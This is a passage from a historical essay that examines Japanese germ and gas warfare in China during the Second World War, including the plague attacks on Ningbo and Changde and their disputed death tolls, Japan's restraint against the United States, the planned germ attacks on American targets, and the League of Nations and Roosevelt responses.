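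Zhou argues that the Japanese had already tried to infect Ningbo on 5 October, when both newspapers reported two aircraft trailing white smoke that cleared slowly. Imoto's diary shows that attacks had begun by then, but none of the passages Zhou quotes links an attack to that day. A Japanese document supports the later date, which also leaves two days before the first illness, a short but possible interval for plague.

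### How many died at Ningbo?

| Count | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial health chief, December 1940 | 67 | Deaths known to his office |
| Local newspaper | 93 | Deaths up to 28 November |
| Chinese government health officials | 97 | Official investigation |
| Two Ningbo researchers, 1994 | 106 | Victims listed by name |
| Wilson, 2016 | 74 | 78 cases |
| Wilson, revised by 2018 | 112 | 165 cases |
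| Kaneko, 1943 | 1,554 | 104 first infections and 1,450 secondary ones |

Apart from Kaneko's total, the counts are fairly close. *Historical reconstruction of the community response, and related epidemiology*, by the American physician Wilson (2016), began with 78 patients, of whom only four survived. By 2018 the reconstruction had 87 more cases but only 38 more deaths, so over half of the added patients survived. The Ningbo researchers' published list of names, which Tsuneishi relies on, is the most useful count because others can check it. About 110 deaths is a sound estimate.

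Kaneko's figure of 1,554 is an estimate, taken from a table of approximate calculations in his paper on how to estimate the effect of such attacks. He claimed almost fourteen deaths from secondary infections, those passed on by the first victims, for each initial death. Ishii's men could not go into Ningbo to count because it was in Chinese hands, and Karasawa Tomio, another defendant at Khabarovsk, testified that they never established the exact results for this reason. It would also have been very hard for Ningbo's doctors and newspapers to miss an additional 1,450 plague deaths.

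Kaneko's figure of 104 may not be independent of the Chinese counts, although Zhou treats their closeness as confirmation. Nishi Toshihide, also tried at Khabarovsk, described a secret film in which Unit 731 presented the attack as a success and cited a Chinese newspaper report of the epidemic as proof. If Kaneko also took his figure from Chinese reports, its agreement with the Chinese counts is weak evidence of the death toll. His paper is still strong evidence that the attack took place, since he had no reason to invent an attack for a secret army report.

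The film was good publicity for Ishii, but in February 1941 he privately told his superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think". Tsuneishi considers the attack a military failure because it put the aircraft at risk and killed few people.

### Natural plague or an attack?

China had natural outbreaks of plague before the Japanese attacks. *Plague prevention and politics in Manchuria, 1910-1931* (1967) cites a count of 43,942 cases, all fatal, in the Manchurian epidemic of 1910–11. When plague appeared in a Chinese city thirty years later, a doctor would not have first suspected an enemy aircraft. People also fell ill days after a raid, when anything the aircraft had dropped might already have been gone.

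Nobody in Ningbo kept a sample. But in late November 1940, Japanese planes dropped small granules on Jinhua, another city in Zhejiang, and local doctors who examined them under a microscope reported plague bacteria. Provincial officials concluded that the Japanese had attacked Jinhua, and inferred from this that they had also caused the earlier outbreaks at Ningbo and Quzhou.

The central government's experts were not convinced. Robert Pollitzer, a plague specialist whom the League of Nations had sent to China, said that a microscope alone could not identify the bacteria with certainty. Rong Qirong, the head of epidemic prevention at the national health administration, visited Zhejiang in January 1941 but found no samples from Ningbo or Quzhou to test, and patient records too incomplete to trace the source. Local doctors had pointed out that few rats died before people fell ill, whereas natural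 bubonic plague usually kills rats first. Rong thought this was not enough to prove an attack. Chen Fangzhi pointed out in a medical journal in 1941 that officials had found germs at Jinhua, where there was no epidemic, but that nobody had found any at Ningbo and Quzhou, where there were epidemics.

Pollitzer and Rong had both been reluctant to blame Japan, but they changed their minds after the attack on Changde in November 1941. Their earlier doubts make their later conclusion more persuasive. But Rong's reasoning was partly circular. He cited the outbreaks in Zhejiang as evidence that Changde had been attacked, and Changde then helped persuade officials that the Zhejiang outbreaks had also been attacks. Foreign governments therefore had some reason to hesitate before accepting China's reports.

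The Khabarovsk testimony did not settle the matter either. Wilson points out that the Soviets may have coerced it and that none of the captured men had taken part directly in the Ningbo attack. Nishi, who had learned about the operation from documents in a safe, placed it between May and July, several months too early. As late as 2020, the historian Cao Shuji dismissed Japan's plague attacks as a nationalist construction and accused Chinese officials, Japanese doctors and staff officers of falsifying the record.

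Cao's argument doesn't easily explain what Imoto and Kaneko wrote, because both were writing during the war, for Japanese readers and not under interrogation. Kaneko might have exaggerated to please his superiors, but Imoto, a staff officer, had little reason to fake months of entries in his own work diary. The Christian Science Monitor's *Belatedly, Japan admits use of germ warfare* reports that even the Tokyo court that refused to compensate victims in 2002 accepted that the army had spread disease in Quzhou, Ningbo and Changde.

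### Changde, November 1941

On the morning of 4 November 1941, a Japanese plane flew over Changde, a city far inland in Hunan province, and plague followed. A Chinese army spokesman accused Japan on 20 November of what a New Zealand newspaper printed two days later as "German warfare", presumably a misprint for germ warfare. The newspaper article, the Gisborne Herald's *GIFT FOOD POISONED* (1941), reported that people had developed bubonic plague after eating food and using clothes that fell from Japanese planes.

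Changde got a much better investigation than Ningbo. Chen Wengui, who ran the laboratory department of an army medical training school, went to the city and dated his report 12 December, less than six weeks after the flight. He attributed the outbreak to infected material from the plane, as did Pollitzer, who also investigated. The papers of the Tokyo tribunal include a copy of Chen's report, *Plague Epidemic in Changteh, Hunan* (1946), with endorsements from two other doctors.

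Estimates of the death toll differ enormously. Tsuneishi puts casualties in single digits and attributes the low number to precautions the Chinese had learned the year before. The 2021 Xinmin Weekly article gives more than 400 deaths. Time reported in 2002 that the Chinese government's figure was 7,643 for the whole area.

These numbers probably measure different things. Doctors can confirm plague only in patients or bodies they examine, so a count of confirmed cases will be too low, especially if the disease reaches villages without a doctor. A count over a wide area includes those deaths, but also people who died of something else or of plague from another source. The evidence for an attack on Changde is good, and the death toll was probably higher than Tsuneishi's figure, but nobody has shown that it reached the thousands.

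### Zhejiang and Jiangxi, 1942

In 1942 the Japanese army fought a large campaign along the railway between Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces, and this time Ishii's men used disease to support the army. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in December 2025 on newly released archives that describe contaminated water and fields along the line. The archives include Kawashima's testimony that Unit 731 and the Nanjing unit worked together on the operation. The Khabarovsk defendants said the germs were meant to infect the Chinese soldiers who would move in as Japanese troops withdrew.

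Some of the victims were Japanese. A Japanese army medic captured by American forces at the end of 1944 told them that Japanese troops had overrun an area their own side had infected. He said more than 10,000 soon fell ill, mostly with cholera but also with dysentery and plague. He had seen statistics at the Nanjing unit's headquarters showing over 1,700 deaths, but thought the true number was higher because officers tended to "pare down unpleasant figures". Similarly, a Japanese soldier who took part in the 1939 biological attack at Nomonhan caught typhoid and died.

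Tsuneishi accepts the medic's account and writes that the general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons afterwards. The account is plausible, since a death rate of about one in six is believable for cholera in wartime hospitals and a medic had little to gain by inventing a Japanese disaster. But every number comes from this one prisoner's memory of documents he had seen. Soldiers on a summer campaign can also catch cholera and dysentery naturally, so biological weapons may not have infected all of the 10,000.

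Chinese losses are even less certain, and Tsuneishi gives no estimate. A September 2025 opinion article in China Daily put deaths from plague and cholera in Zhejiang alone at over 50,000.

Some people in the area blame the attacks for lifelong injuries. Zhao Zhengnan (2015), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, visited Cui Juying, an 87-year-old woman in Quzhou who was being treated for "rotten leg disease", a local name for ulcers that do not heal. Survivors attribute the ulcers to anthrax and glanders, a horse disease that people can catch. Tsuchiya, who wanted the patients to receive proper care, warned in 2005 that nobody had proved the connection.

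### Did biological weapons kill 300,000 people?

*China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, states that Japan's biological weapons killed more than 300,000 people in China, but gives no source or breakdown. Other Chinese newspapers repeat the number, citing Xinhua.

The regional claims add up to more than Xinhua's national total. The 2025 opinion article in China Daily lists 210,000 cholera deaths in Yunnan and 200,000 in Shandong, besides the 50,000 in Zhejiang, which together make 460,000. Xinmin Weekly cites a 2003 book that claims 427,500 deaths in western Shandong in 1943, more than twice China Daily's figure for the province and well above Xinhua's for the country. Xinhua's total must therefore leave out some of these claims or reduce them, but it is impossible to tell which.

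The Shandong claim shows how such numbers can go wrong. The book relies on confessions by Japanese prisoners of war. One of them, Hayashi Shigemi, admitted that his division's water-supply team had spread cholera in the area in August and September 1943. Another confessed to taking part as a machine-gunner. These men could know what their units did, but they could not count deaths across half a province. Cholera was also common in wartime China, so a historian who attributes every cholera death in a region to an attack will overstate the attack's effect, perhaps many times over.

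The figure of 300,000 deaths is best treated as a claim rather than an estimate until somebody publishes how it was reached. The named and medically confirmed victims of the city attacks number in the low hundreds. Thousands more deaths are likely, and tens of thousands are possible if the 1942 outbreaks were as bad as Chinese accounts suggest. A very large total is conceivable, because an epidemic can keep killing long after the people who started it have left. But 300,000 would be thirty times the 10,000 deaths that Deng and Evans attribute to gas, which the Japanese army found far more useful.

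### The Hailar records

On 12 August 2026 the museum on the site of Unit 731 in Harbin released 185 pages of personnel records from the unit's branch at Hailar, near the Soviet and Mongolian borders. The records are forms that members of the branch filled in after the war, when they left the army, at the request of Japan's health and welfare ministry. The forms cover 156 members and give their ranks, duties, transfers and later whereabouts.

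Some of the men had joined under the names of ordinary infantry units. Global Times' *New archives on notorious Unit 731 reveal Japanese military's cover-up* (2026) names three of these units, Manchuria Units 97, 177 and 201. The recruits trained for three months at Unit 731's headquarters and then went to Hailar. Jin Shicheng, a researcher at the museum, concludes that the army was hiding its germ warfare staff. The transfers make this a reasonable inference, and it would explain why historians who searched only for Unit 731's name could miss people who served in it.

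Researchers can also use the forms to check testimony. The museum released a 70-minute interview, recorded in 2016, with Tanizaki Hitoshi, a former Hailar medic. He said that one section of the branch grew bacteria and that the men burned their buildings when they retreated. His form confirms that he served there, but not the rest of his account.

The records add most to what historians know about what happened to the men after the war. Soviet forces captured 145 of the 156, whereas most of the staff at Pingfan escaped to Japan. Soviet courts at Khabarovsk tried four of the Hailar men between April and September 1950, after the better-known trial of December 1949. As Xinhua and Global Times describe them, the forms contain nothing about the attacks on Ningbo, Changde or Zhejiang, and nothing that would help establish the number of dead.

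## Why did Japan hold back against the United States?

Two months after the gas shelling at Yichang, the Japanese army attacked the United States and Britain under orders not to use gas against either. Fear of American retaliation is the best explanation, but American and Chinese troops also differed in equipment and in where they fought, and those differences may have mattered too. Most of the officers who later explained the policy feared prosecution as war criminals, which may have affected their accounts.

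### The orders

In July 1941, before Pearl Harbor, the army moved into southern French Indochina, and the Army Chief of Staff, Sugiyama Hajime, issued a directive that explicitly prohibited gas there. Only a year earlier, the emperor had approved the army's use of gas in south China. The historian Herbert Bix, in a biography of the emperor excerpted by Far Outliers, presumes that the high command did not want to use gas on Western nations that could retaliate with it. This is only an inference, and the army had little need for gas in Indochina anyway, because the French authorities had agreed under pressure to let the troops in.

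The order of December 1941 left the gas munitions with the troops. According to Grunden, Japanese forces in the Pacific were to use them only in defence, and only if the Allies used gas first. In 1942 the chemical warfare school at Narashino stopped teaching offensive gas warfare, and the army disbanded or reassigned most of its offensive gas units. Three 521-man gas battalions formed in Manchuria in 1941 lasted only until 1942. Over the same period, Japan's use of gas in China increased.

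In the summer of 1944 the army recalled its gas munitions from the front to rear depots. GHQ, AFPAC traces this decision to Japanese leaders' fear that Germany, facing defeat, would turn to gas and that the Allies would then retaliate against Japan as well. The leaders also worried that a desperate Japanese unit, cut off from its superiors, might start a gas war without orders. They were even prepared to ignore small, local uses of gas by the Allies. In September the plant on Okunoshima switched to making conventional explosives.

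GHQ, AFPAC dates Japan's definite decision not to start a gas war to mid-1944. The 1941 order therefore restrained field commanders but did not settle the question in Tokyo. Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, said that the Army General Staff wanted to use gas as the Americans closed in, especially during the Mariana Islands campaign in mid-1944, and that he refused.

### The exceptions

Japanese soldiers did use toxic smoke against American troops on 23 and 28 January 1943, when Japan was close to losing Guadalcanal. An American list of incidents describes the smoke as a choking gas but does not record how the soldiers released it. Grunden thinks that a few desperate men acted without a plan. The United States did not retaliate with gas. The recall of 1944 was meant to prevent incidents like these.

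The evidence from Burma is weaker. A US War Department bulletin of September 1942, reproduced in Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends*, reported that the Japanese had supplied toxic smoke candles to Burmese troops fighting alongside them. The candles contained an arsenic compound that irritated the nose and throat, as Red agent does. The bulletin shows that these troops had the candles, but not that they lit them. The website *Poison Gas in World War II* cites Louis Allen's history of the campaign for an allegation that Japanese forces used gas on British troops in Burma. One reference on a general website is not enough to establish an attack.

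The historian of science Tanaka Hiroaki concludes in *Japan's Poison Gas Warfare and Chemists* (2024) that Japan made almost no organised use of gas against American and British forces. That seems right even if every reported incident was real.

Prisoners of war may have been another exception. According to the Associated Press's *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*, the historian Yuki Tanaka accused the Japanese of testing poison on captives, including Americans. If he was right, the order to field commanders did not protect American prisoners, on whom experimenters could hope to test poison without Washington ever finding out.

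### What Tojo told the Americans

Lieutenant Colonel John Beebe of the US Chemical Warfare Service questioned Tojo on 2 April 1946, about a month before the Tokyo trial opened. Tojo had been war minister from July 1940 to July 1944 and prime minister for most of that time. From February 1944 he was also Chief of the Army General Staff. He told Beebe, "I made a tremendous fuss about this and absolutely forbade its use", and gave three reasons:

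- International law and treaties bound Japan not to use gas.
- Japan could never match the industrial capacity of the United States.
- Japan was a crowded island country, and gas attacks from the air would have been disastrous for it.

The first reason does not explain Japan's restraint, because Japan used chemical weapons in China, where its treaty obligations were at least as strict. Tojo admitted in the same interview that he had approved tear gas and sneezing gas there. When Beebe asked how that fitted with international law, Tojo returned to his comparison with the police and then asked, "How about the atom bomb?" His approvals were consistent with a belief that the law banned only casualty agents. Even that narrower ban did not restrain the army in China, where Japanese troops used mustard gas, a casualty agent, at Yichang while he was war minister.

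Tojo's other two reasons both concern retaliation, and the government's civil defence preparations are evidence that it took the danger seriously. Between 1941 and 1945 it distributed about 9.7 million gas masks to civilians in the main cities, more than three-quarters of them by the end of 1942. But the masks were of poor quality, there were only enough for roughly one person in eight, and the whole country had four public gas shelters. The distribution shows that officials were thinking about gas attacks on Japanese cities long before American bombers could reach them in force. It does not prove why the army held back, because the government may have handed out masks simply as part of its preparations for air raids.

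Tojo's claim to have forbidden gas is doubtful for most of the war because the war minister, according to GHQ, AFPAC, had little control over the general staff and none over armies in the field. The claim is more believable for the Marianas campaign, when he was also Chief of the Army General Staff. Tojo said that Sugiyama had supported him, but Sugiyama had killed himself in September 1945 and could not confirm it.

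### How reliable is the American report?

The case that Japan held back mainly because it feared retaliation relies partly on statements by men such as Tojo, Hata and Kawabe, and Grunden concludes that all three were obviously lying on many points. GHQ, AFPAC considered Tojo "generally reliable" because nobody else had been so close to questions of policy. His closeness to policy is a reason to think he knew the answers, but not that he gave them honestly.

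The investigators acknowledged these problems, writing that the evidence was often contradictory and that witnesses were reluctant to discuss policy or the actual use of gas. American fire raids had burned many records, and the Japanese government had destroyed most of the rest at the surrender. The report is strongest on things the investigators could inspect, such as stocks, factories and masks, and weakest on motives.

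A Japanese general who feared prosecution had an obvious reason to say that he had respected the law. He had less to gain by saying that he had feared American gas, so that part of the testimony deserves more weight. But his questioners would have liked that answer, and they were unlikely to doubt it because they thought highly of gas as a weapon. They belonged to the US Army branch responsible for gas, and they ended their report by arguing that an all-out Allied gas war would have shortened the war and prevented many casualties.

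Major General Akiyama Kinsei told the Americans in October 1945 that President Roosevelt's threat of retaliation had probably kept gas attacks from spreading across the Pacific. Akiyama had run the Narashino school, but only until 1940, two years before the threat. His opinion was informed, but it is not evidence of what the high command decided. The army's 1941 orders also came before the threat, and Tojo said the threat merely "strengthened my own ideas".

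### Did Japan need gas against the Americans?

GHQ, AFPAC gives a simpler and partly true explanation for the first months of the war: Japan was winning too quickly to need gas. But the army issued its order against gas when the attack began, before it had won anything, and it would not have needed to forbid a weapon it simply had no use for. Japanese troops had also used gas in China while they were winning, because it saved them casualties. And not all the early victories were easy, since American and Filipino troops held out on the Bataan peninsula in the Philippines until April 1942.

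This explanation doesn't work for the years after 1942, when the Japanese were losing. Another is that gas was poorly suited to the Pacific. Grunden points out that in China the Japanese tended to use gas when attacking over open country, whereas on the islands they were defending small areas at close quarters. A defender who releases gas on a small island may easily hit his own men, and he cannot follow it up with an advance as the infantry did at Wuhan.

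Japanese planners do not seem to have thought the difficulty of using gas on the islands decisive, though it was real. Yichang was a defensive battle, and Japanese training recognised that gas had particular value in defence. If Tojo told the truth about the Marianas, the general staff wanted to use gas on the kind of island where it was supposedly impractical. American experiments in late 1943 also suggested that mustard gas would be highly effective in humid jungle. Poor conditions on the islands also cannot explain Japan's restraint in early 1942, when it was attacking on large land masses in Malaya, Burma and the Philippines.

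A more serious alternative to the retaliation explanation is that American and British troops had masks and training. Red agent worked in China because so few Chinese soldiers had masks. A few hundred candles would have gained much less against American or British troops, so the Japanese army gave up less by holding back. Mustard would still have worked to some extent, but Japan had too little of it for a long gas war.

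Japan's limited capacity for gas warfare helps explain its restraint because it gave Japan reason to fear retaliation. GHQ, AFPAC judged that at no point could Japan have fought a large-scale gas war against a first-class power. Japan had enough gas for hundreds of attacks in China, and it could have used the same munitions in a few battles against the Americans. But it lacked the means to fight the gas war that might have followed.

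Late in the war Japan's weakness mattered more directly. Japanese planners considered using gas against an American landing on the home islands but rejected the idea, partly because stocks were too small and the few remaining aircraft had to carry explosives for suicide attacks. They also knew that Japan's cities could not withstand gas attacks in return. By 1945 the army had so many reasons not to use gas that we can't tell from its restraint how much any one of them mattered.

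### Hengyang, July 1944

The best test comes from China. In July 1944 the Japanese 11th Army was besieging Hengyang, a city in Hunan. General Hata, still the commander in China, wrote in his diary on 15 July that Tokyo had forbidden the use of Red agent in the attack. Yamada Akira's *The Balloon Bomb Operation and Preparations for the Decisive Battle in the Homeland* (2024) reproduces the entry.

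According to Yamada, the Chinese protested on 30 June about Japanese use of gas at Hengyang and issued a warning. In July the army section of Imperial General Headquarters judged that the United States might use gas. Hata wrote that the 11th Army had gone to some trouble to prepare a good supply of Red agent. He was plainly annoyed that Headquarters, alarmed by Chinese propaganda, then stopped its use because it would give the Americans a pretext to use their own gas.

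At Hengyang, the Japanese were attacking on the mainland against a Chinese army still poorly protected against gas. Hata recorded that a shortage of ammunition had already held up the attack, so gas would have been especially useful. Masks, terrain, a defensive position and a lack of need therefore cannot explain this ban. Nor had Japan accepted any new legal obligation. But the Americans had become much more dangerous. They had just captured Saipan, in the Marianas, which put Japan's main cities within range of their bombers.

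The diary is also better evidence than the interrogations, because Hata wrote it during the war, before he had any reason to prepare a defence. He was reporting his superiors' motive and may have simplified it. But Tanaka Hiroaki also records a ban by the Chief of the Army General Staff that month, and thinks the army wanted to avoid a gas war with the United States.

The entry contradicts what Hata told Beebe two years later, when he said he had never ordered his troops in China to stop using tear gas and sneezing gas. He and Tojo also claimed that the policy of using both had continued until at least late 1944. Hata's treatment of Red agent as gas in his diary, and headquarters' fear that the Americans would also treat it as gas, are more damaging to the generals' legal defence.

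The ban may not have held everywhere. Chinese documents allege gas attacks up to 8 May 1945, though some of the late reports may be mistaken, or units may have disobeyed the ban. In February 1945 the Japanese army in China also set up a new chemical section of 79 men to prepare its troops for gas warfare, which may have been a precaution in case the Americans used gas first.

The evidence from Hengyang does not prove why the army issued its order in December 1941, when American bombers were much further away. But that order fits the same motive, and the main alternatives explain it less well. Grunden is therefore probably right that an enemy's perceived ability to retaliate in kind mattered most. Perceived ability matters here because the United States was not ready to fight a large gas war in the Pacific for most of the conflict, and Japanese leaders were thinking of what American industry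 could eventually produce. Allied soldiers' masks probably mattered too, because they made gas less effective and Japan therefore gave up less by not using it.

### Was the emperor cautious?

Several Japanese witnesses partly credited the emperor with Japan's restraint. Officials of the Narashino school said that offensive training ended in 1942 because he feared that troops would use gas without authority. Most of the officers whom GHQ, AFPAC questioned said that gas attacks on the Western powers would have required his personal decision, because retaliation could harm Japanese civilians so severely.

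These witnesses had reason to shield him, however, and he approved gas for south China in 1940, which shows that he had no general objection to it. Wakabayashi writes that he issued orders to deploy gas weapons in China, if not actually to use them.

A wartime source supports a narrower version of the claim. In February 1944 the army reported to the emperor on its plan to send bomb-carrying balloons across the Pacific. Tsuboshima Fumio, one of the emperor's military aides, wrote in his diary that the emperor asked whether a stray balloon might land in the Soviet Union and cause a diplomatic incident. Japan was then at peace with the Soviet Union and was in no position to fight another powerful enemy. If the emperor was equally careful about gas, it was probably also because he feared retaliation.

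### Plans for germ attacks on American targets

Japanese officers also considered using biological weapons against the United States, but the evidence for most of these plans is poor. *I-400 and Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night* (Cox, 2021) describes three of them. Cox heads the US Navy's history office but relies mainly on popular books, and repeats a Chinese death toll from germ warfare of over 500,000, which is higher than even the Chinese state media's figure. *Tokyo Must Address the Actions of Its Wartime 'Killing Machine'* (Los Angeles Times) reports a fourth plan, recalled by a Unit 731 veteran named Mizobuchi. Yamada's evidence on the balloons is much better, because it includes wartime documents.

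| Target | Date | Weapon | What stopped it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bataan | Early 1942 | Plague fleas | The defenders surrendered | Cox |
| United States | From 1943 | Plague, by balloon | Germs were unusable at that altitude | Yamada |
| American cattle | 1944 | Cattle virus, by balloon | Tojo reportedly feared reprisals | Yamada |
| Saipan | June 1944 | Germs | Unclear | Los Angeles Times |
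| Iwo Jima | 1945 | Germs, by glider | The gliders never reached Unit 731 | Cox |
| San Diego | September 1945 | Plague fleas, by submarine and aircraft | A veto, then Japan's surrender | Cox |

The general staff's interest in such weapons is well documented. On 15 August 1942, two months after Japan's defeat at Midway, its operations section listed the "decisive weapons" it wanted scientists to invent. It hoped for a larger Unit 731 and better plague weapons within a year or two, and for balloons that could cross the Pacific and chemicals to destroy farmland within several years. Later still, it wanted a weapon to exterminate hostile peoples. Yamada finds no sign in the document that the operations section worried about international law, which is further evidence against Tojo's first reason.

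Some of this interest clearly survived the failure in Zhejiang that year, although Tsuneishi thinks the general staff lost confidence in biological weapons after it. He also says Japan could not have made a serious germ attack on the Americans for most of the war, because Ishii's unit did not perfect its plague bomb, a pottery casing filled with infected fleas, until the end of 1944.

### The balloons

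Japan launched about 9,300 balloons against North America between November 1944 and April 1945. They carried ordinary bombs and incendiaries, and killed six people, all in Oregon. After the war, American investigators suspected a link with germ warfare but could neither prove it nor rule it out. Yamada's documents show a link at the planning stage.

The army first intended the balloons to carry plague. Two men connected with Unit 731 joined the project, including Kaneko Jun'ichi, the doctor whose secret paper lists the attack on Ningbo. But the balloons flew at about 10,000 metres, and the researchers found that bacteria were unusable at that height.

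The army then turned to rinderpest, a highly infectious cattle disease. A field test in May 1944 killed ten cattle, and the army considered making twenty tons of the virus to wipe out American herds. Each balloon could lift about 35 kilograms, so carrying that much would have taken at least 570 balloons. Yamada estimates that about 1,000 of the 9,300 balloons actually launched reached North America. At that rate, about sixty of the virus balloons would have arrived. That could have been enough to start an epidemic if cattle came into contact with the virus, but nobody knows whether it would have survived the journey.

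Kuba Noboru, an army veterinary researcher on the project, explained in a 1990 memoir why the army gave up the plan. Officers and scientists had agreed at a meeting that the attack was possible. A staff officer left to consult Tojo and returned with Tojo's objection that if Japan destroyed America's cattle, the Americans might burn Japan's rice at harvest time. The group then dropped the plan.

This is the clearest account of Japanese leaders giving up a biological attack on the United States because they feared retaliation, though the retaliation Tojo supposedly feared was not biological. But Kuba wrote 46 years later and dated the decision to September 1944, when Tojo no longer held any post. Yamada notes the problem and thinks the army made the decision in either July or September. July would fit the ban on gas at Hengyang and the end of Tojo's time in office. The army's October 1944 order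 lists only bombs and incendiaries, which confirms that the army had abandoned the virus by then, but the order gives no reason.

Fear of retaliation may also have restrained biological warfare less than it restrained gas warfare. In 1939 Ishii's men contaminated a river used by Soviet troops, even though the Soviet Union was a great power with its own chemical weapons. The attack was small and secret, and a victim could easily have mistaken its effects for natural disease. An attacker who expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation.

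### Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night

The best-known plan was also one of the last. According to Cox, Ishii proposed in 1945 to send five large submarines to California, each carrying three small aircraft. The pilots would release plague fleas over coastal cities, starting with San Diego, and crash their planes. Ishii's staff completed the plan in late March and set the attack for 22 September. Mizobuchi said he helped train the pilots in July.

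The Chief of the Army General Staff, Umezu Yoshijiro, vetoed the plan when he first saw it. Cox writes that he did so partly because the navy did not have five submarines of the right class, and that he became interested again in August, when he thought more might be ready. Only two submarines of that class ever entered service as aircraft carriers. Older submarines could have replaced some of the missing ones, but a Japanese navy specialist quoted by Weapons and Warfare doubted that the navy would have lent the army its best vessels while preparing to defend Japan.

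Cox thinks an attack was probably feasible but doubts that it would have caused an epidemic like those in China, because American sanitation and medical care were better. Nothing in this account shows that fear of retaliation stopped the plan. Cox presents the plan as revenge for the fire raids on Japanese cities, which had already killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The same raids led army planners to decide that they could not risk using gas on the beaches, apparently because some officers thought Japan still had too much to lose. Ishii was prepared to attack regardless of what Japan might still lose.

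## What did other powers do while China was being attacked?

Japan refrained from using gas against the Americans mainly because it feared they would retaliate with their own. China could not threaten to do the same, so it asked other governments to act on its behalf. The League of Nations passed two cautious resolutions on gas in 1938, and President Roosevelt made a public threat in June 1942 that he never carried out.

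### The League of Nations

China first complained to the League in October 1937, when its delegates reported that Japan had used mustard gas on the way from Shanghai to Nanjing. Jeanne Guillemin describes the complaint in her chapter of the volume edited by Friedrich and colleagues. That month the League's Assembly promised China "moral support" and asked members to consider what aid each could give. Japan had left the League in 1933 and could ignore both the complaint and the Assembly's response.

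China sent a more specific warning on 9 May 1938. According to a summary by SIPRI, the Swedish peace research institute, China reported that Japanese forces in Shandong had already used gas several times and that two battalions of chemical troops had sailed from Kobe for the same front on 19 April. On 10 May China's representative, Wellington Koo, asked the League's Council to prevent "a heinous crime". In a resolution on 14 May, the Council recalled that international law condemned toxic gas, said the world would disapprove "should resort be had to it", and asked governments to pass on any information they obtained.

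The paragraph on gas did not name Japan, and it treated the use of gas as a possibility, although China had reported that gas had already been used. GHQ, AFPAC later overstated the resolution by describing it as condemning Japan's use of gas. Poland abstained on the resolution as a whole but accepted the paragraph on gas because it contained no opinion "on specific facts", according to a New Zealand delegate's report in the National Library of New Zealand. The Otago Daily Times' *Use of Poison Gas* (1938) printed the news from Geneva beside a Japanese spokesman's denial that Japan had used gas or was considering it.

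In August China complained again. Papers Past's *Alleged Use of Poison Gas* reports China's claim that Japanese gas wiped out two battalions, 1,000 men in all, near Ruichang on the middle Yangtze on 22 August. The War Office in Tokyo conceded only that its troops might have used a harmless smoke screen. But the Japanese army's training manual describes the attack with 600 candles on the Yangtze that morning. China was probably complaining about this attack or one close to it, though "wiped out" may have exaggerated the losses.

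On 19 September China asked the League for more than "platonic resolutions", in the words of another New Zealand report in the National Library of New Zealand. China wanted an embargo on arms, raw materials and credit for Japan, effective measures against gas, and a commission of neutral observers to investigate gas attacks on the spot.

The Council answered on 30 September that members could impose sanctions individually, but that the conditions for doing so together were "not yet assured" (League of Nations, 1938). It invited governments with diplomats in China to look into reported cases "so far as this may prove practicable", rather than sending observers.

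Britain's representative accepted the resolution on gas but called the evidence diverse and conflicting. He had some reason for saying so, since China had given the League a captured Japanese plan for tear gas as proof of chlorine. But a British doctor had examined the victims of Matang in July, and China's official news agency had published his findings. British intelligence in Hong Kong obtained the captured Red candle in September, although the analysis may have come too late for the meeting. SIPRI writes that few delegations apart from the British doubted that Japan had used gas.

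The Council's main difficulty was that its members did not want to confront Japan. Sanctions had already failed to stop Italy using gas in Ethiopia, and Sweden reminded the meeting that it did not consider sanctions compulsory. The Soviet delegate, Maxim Litvinov, said that his government would join collective measures but others would not, and that the report could "neither deter aggressors nor stop aggression". Britain and France signed the Munich agreement with Hitler that same day, and war in Europe worried them far more than gas in China. The Japanese army was then midway through the Wuhan campaign and routinely using gas.

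### What Washington knew by November 1941

The United States never joined the League, but its diplomats and officers in China had been collecting evidence of gas attacks since 1937. Brigadier General Sherman Miles, the acting head of army intelligence, summarized this evidence on 15 November 1941 in the file that Wakabayashi transcribed. China had by then announced 876 attacks. Miles wrote that nobody could check this figure and that most reports were unconfirmed, but he judged the evidence "conclusive" in a few cases.

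One of his cases came from Fujian, on the south-east coast. In July 1941 an American missionary, Charles Winter, visited a hospital where about twenty Chinese soldiers had burns, some a foot square, but no bullet or shrapnel wounds. The soldiers said small gas shells had burst a few yards away, and the Japanese had not then tried to take their position. This fits Miles's view that many attacks were experiments or training. He also thought the Japanese used gas in emergencies, as at Yichang, and would use it in future "whenever and wherever it seems necessary or profitable".

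Miles sent the file to sixteen people and offices, listing the president first. Wakabayashi finds remarkably little concern for China in the file. The Chemical Warfare Service, for example, wanted to know which gases the Japanese had fired at Yichang, how long the gases had lingered and whether China planned to retaliate. Wakabayashi asks why a government already citing Japanese aggression to justify trade sanctions did not make more of the gas attacks.

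The file's tone is weak evidence of indifference, since intelligence officers were responsible for assessing a likely enemy's weapons, while others set policy. Roosevelt had also denounced Japan's use of gas as early as 1938, according to Grunden. But the US government clearly knew enough by November 1941 to have protested much more strongly.

### Roosevelt's two warnings

*Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) describes a disagreement in Roosevelt's cabinet after Pearl Harbor over whether to make any public statement on gas. Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted the United States to announce that it would observe the Geneva Protocol, which it had not ratified. Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought an announcement would start a political quarrel at home, delay gas production and make the country look weak. He believed that the best policy for the moment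 was "to keep our mouths tight shut" and that only fear of retaliation would deter Japan.

According to *Pressing at the Limits*, a study of wartime gas policy, Stalin warned Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, that Germany was preparing to use gas against the Soviet Union, and on 10 May 1942 Churchill threatened massive retaliation if it did. His threat made it difficult for other powers to stay silent about gas attacks in China. In a message in U.S. State Department records, China reported that Japanese aircraft had dropped gas bombs at Jiande, in Zhejiang, and asked Washington for a statement "couched in sternest tones" and modelled on Churchill's.

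On 5 June 1942, Roosevelt announced that if Japan persisted in using gas against China or any other ally, his government would regard this "as though taken against the United States" and respond with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" (*Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*). This was extended deterrence, a threat by one state to punish an attack on another.

In June 1943 Roosevelt issued a second warning, to all the Axis powers. Papers Past's *Gas Warfare* reports that he threatened "full and swift retaliation in kind" against munitions centres, ports and other military targets. This time he also promised that the United States would never use gas unless its enemies used it first.

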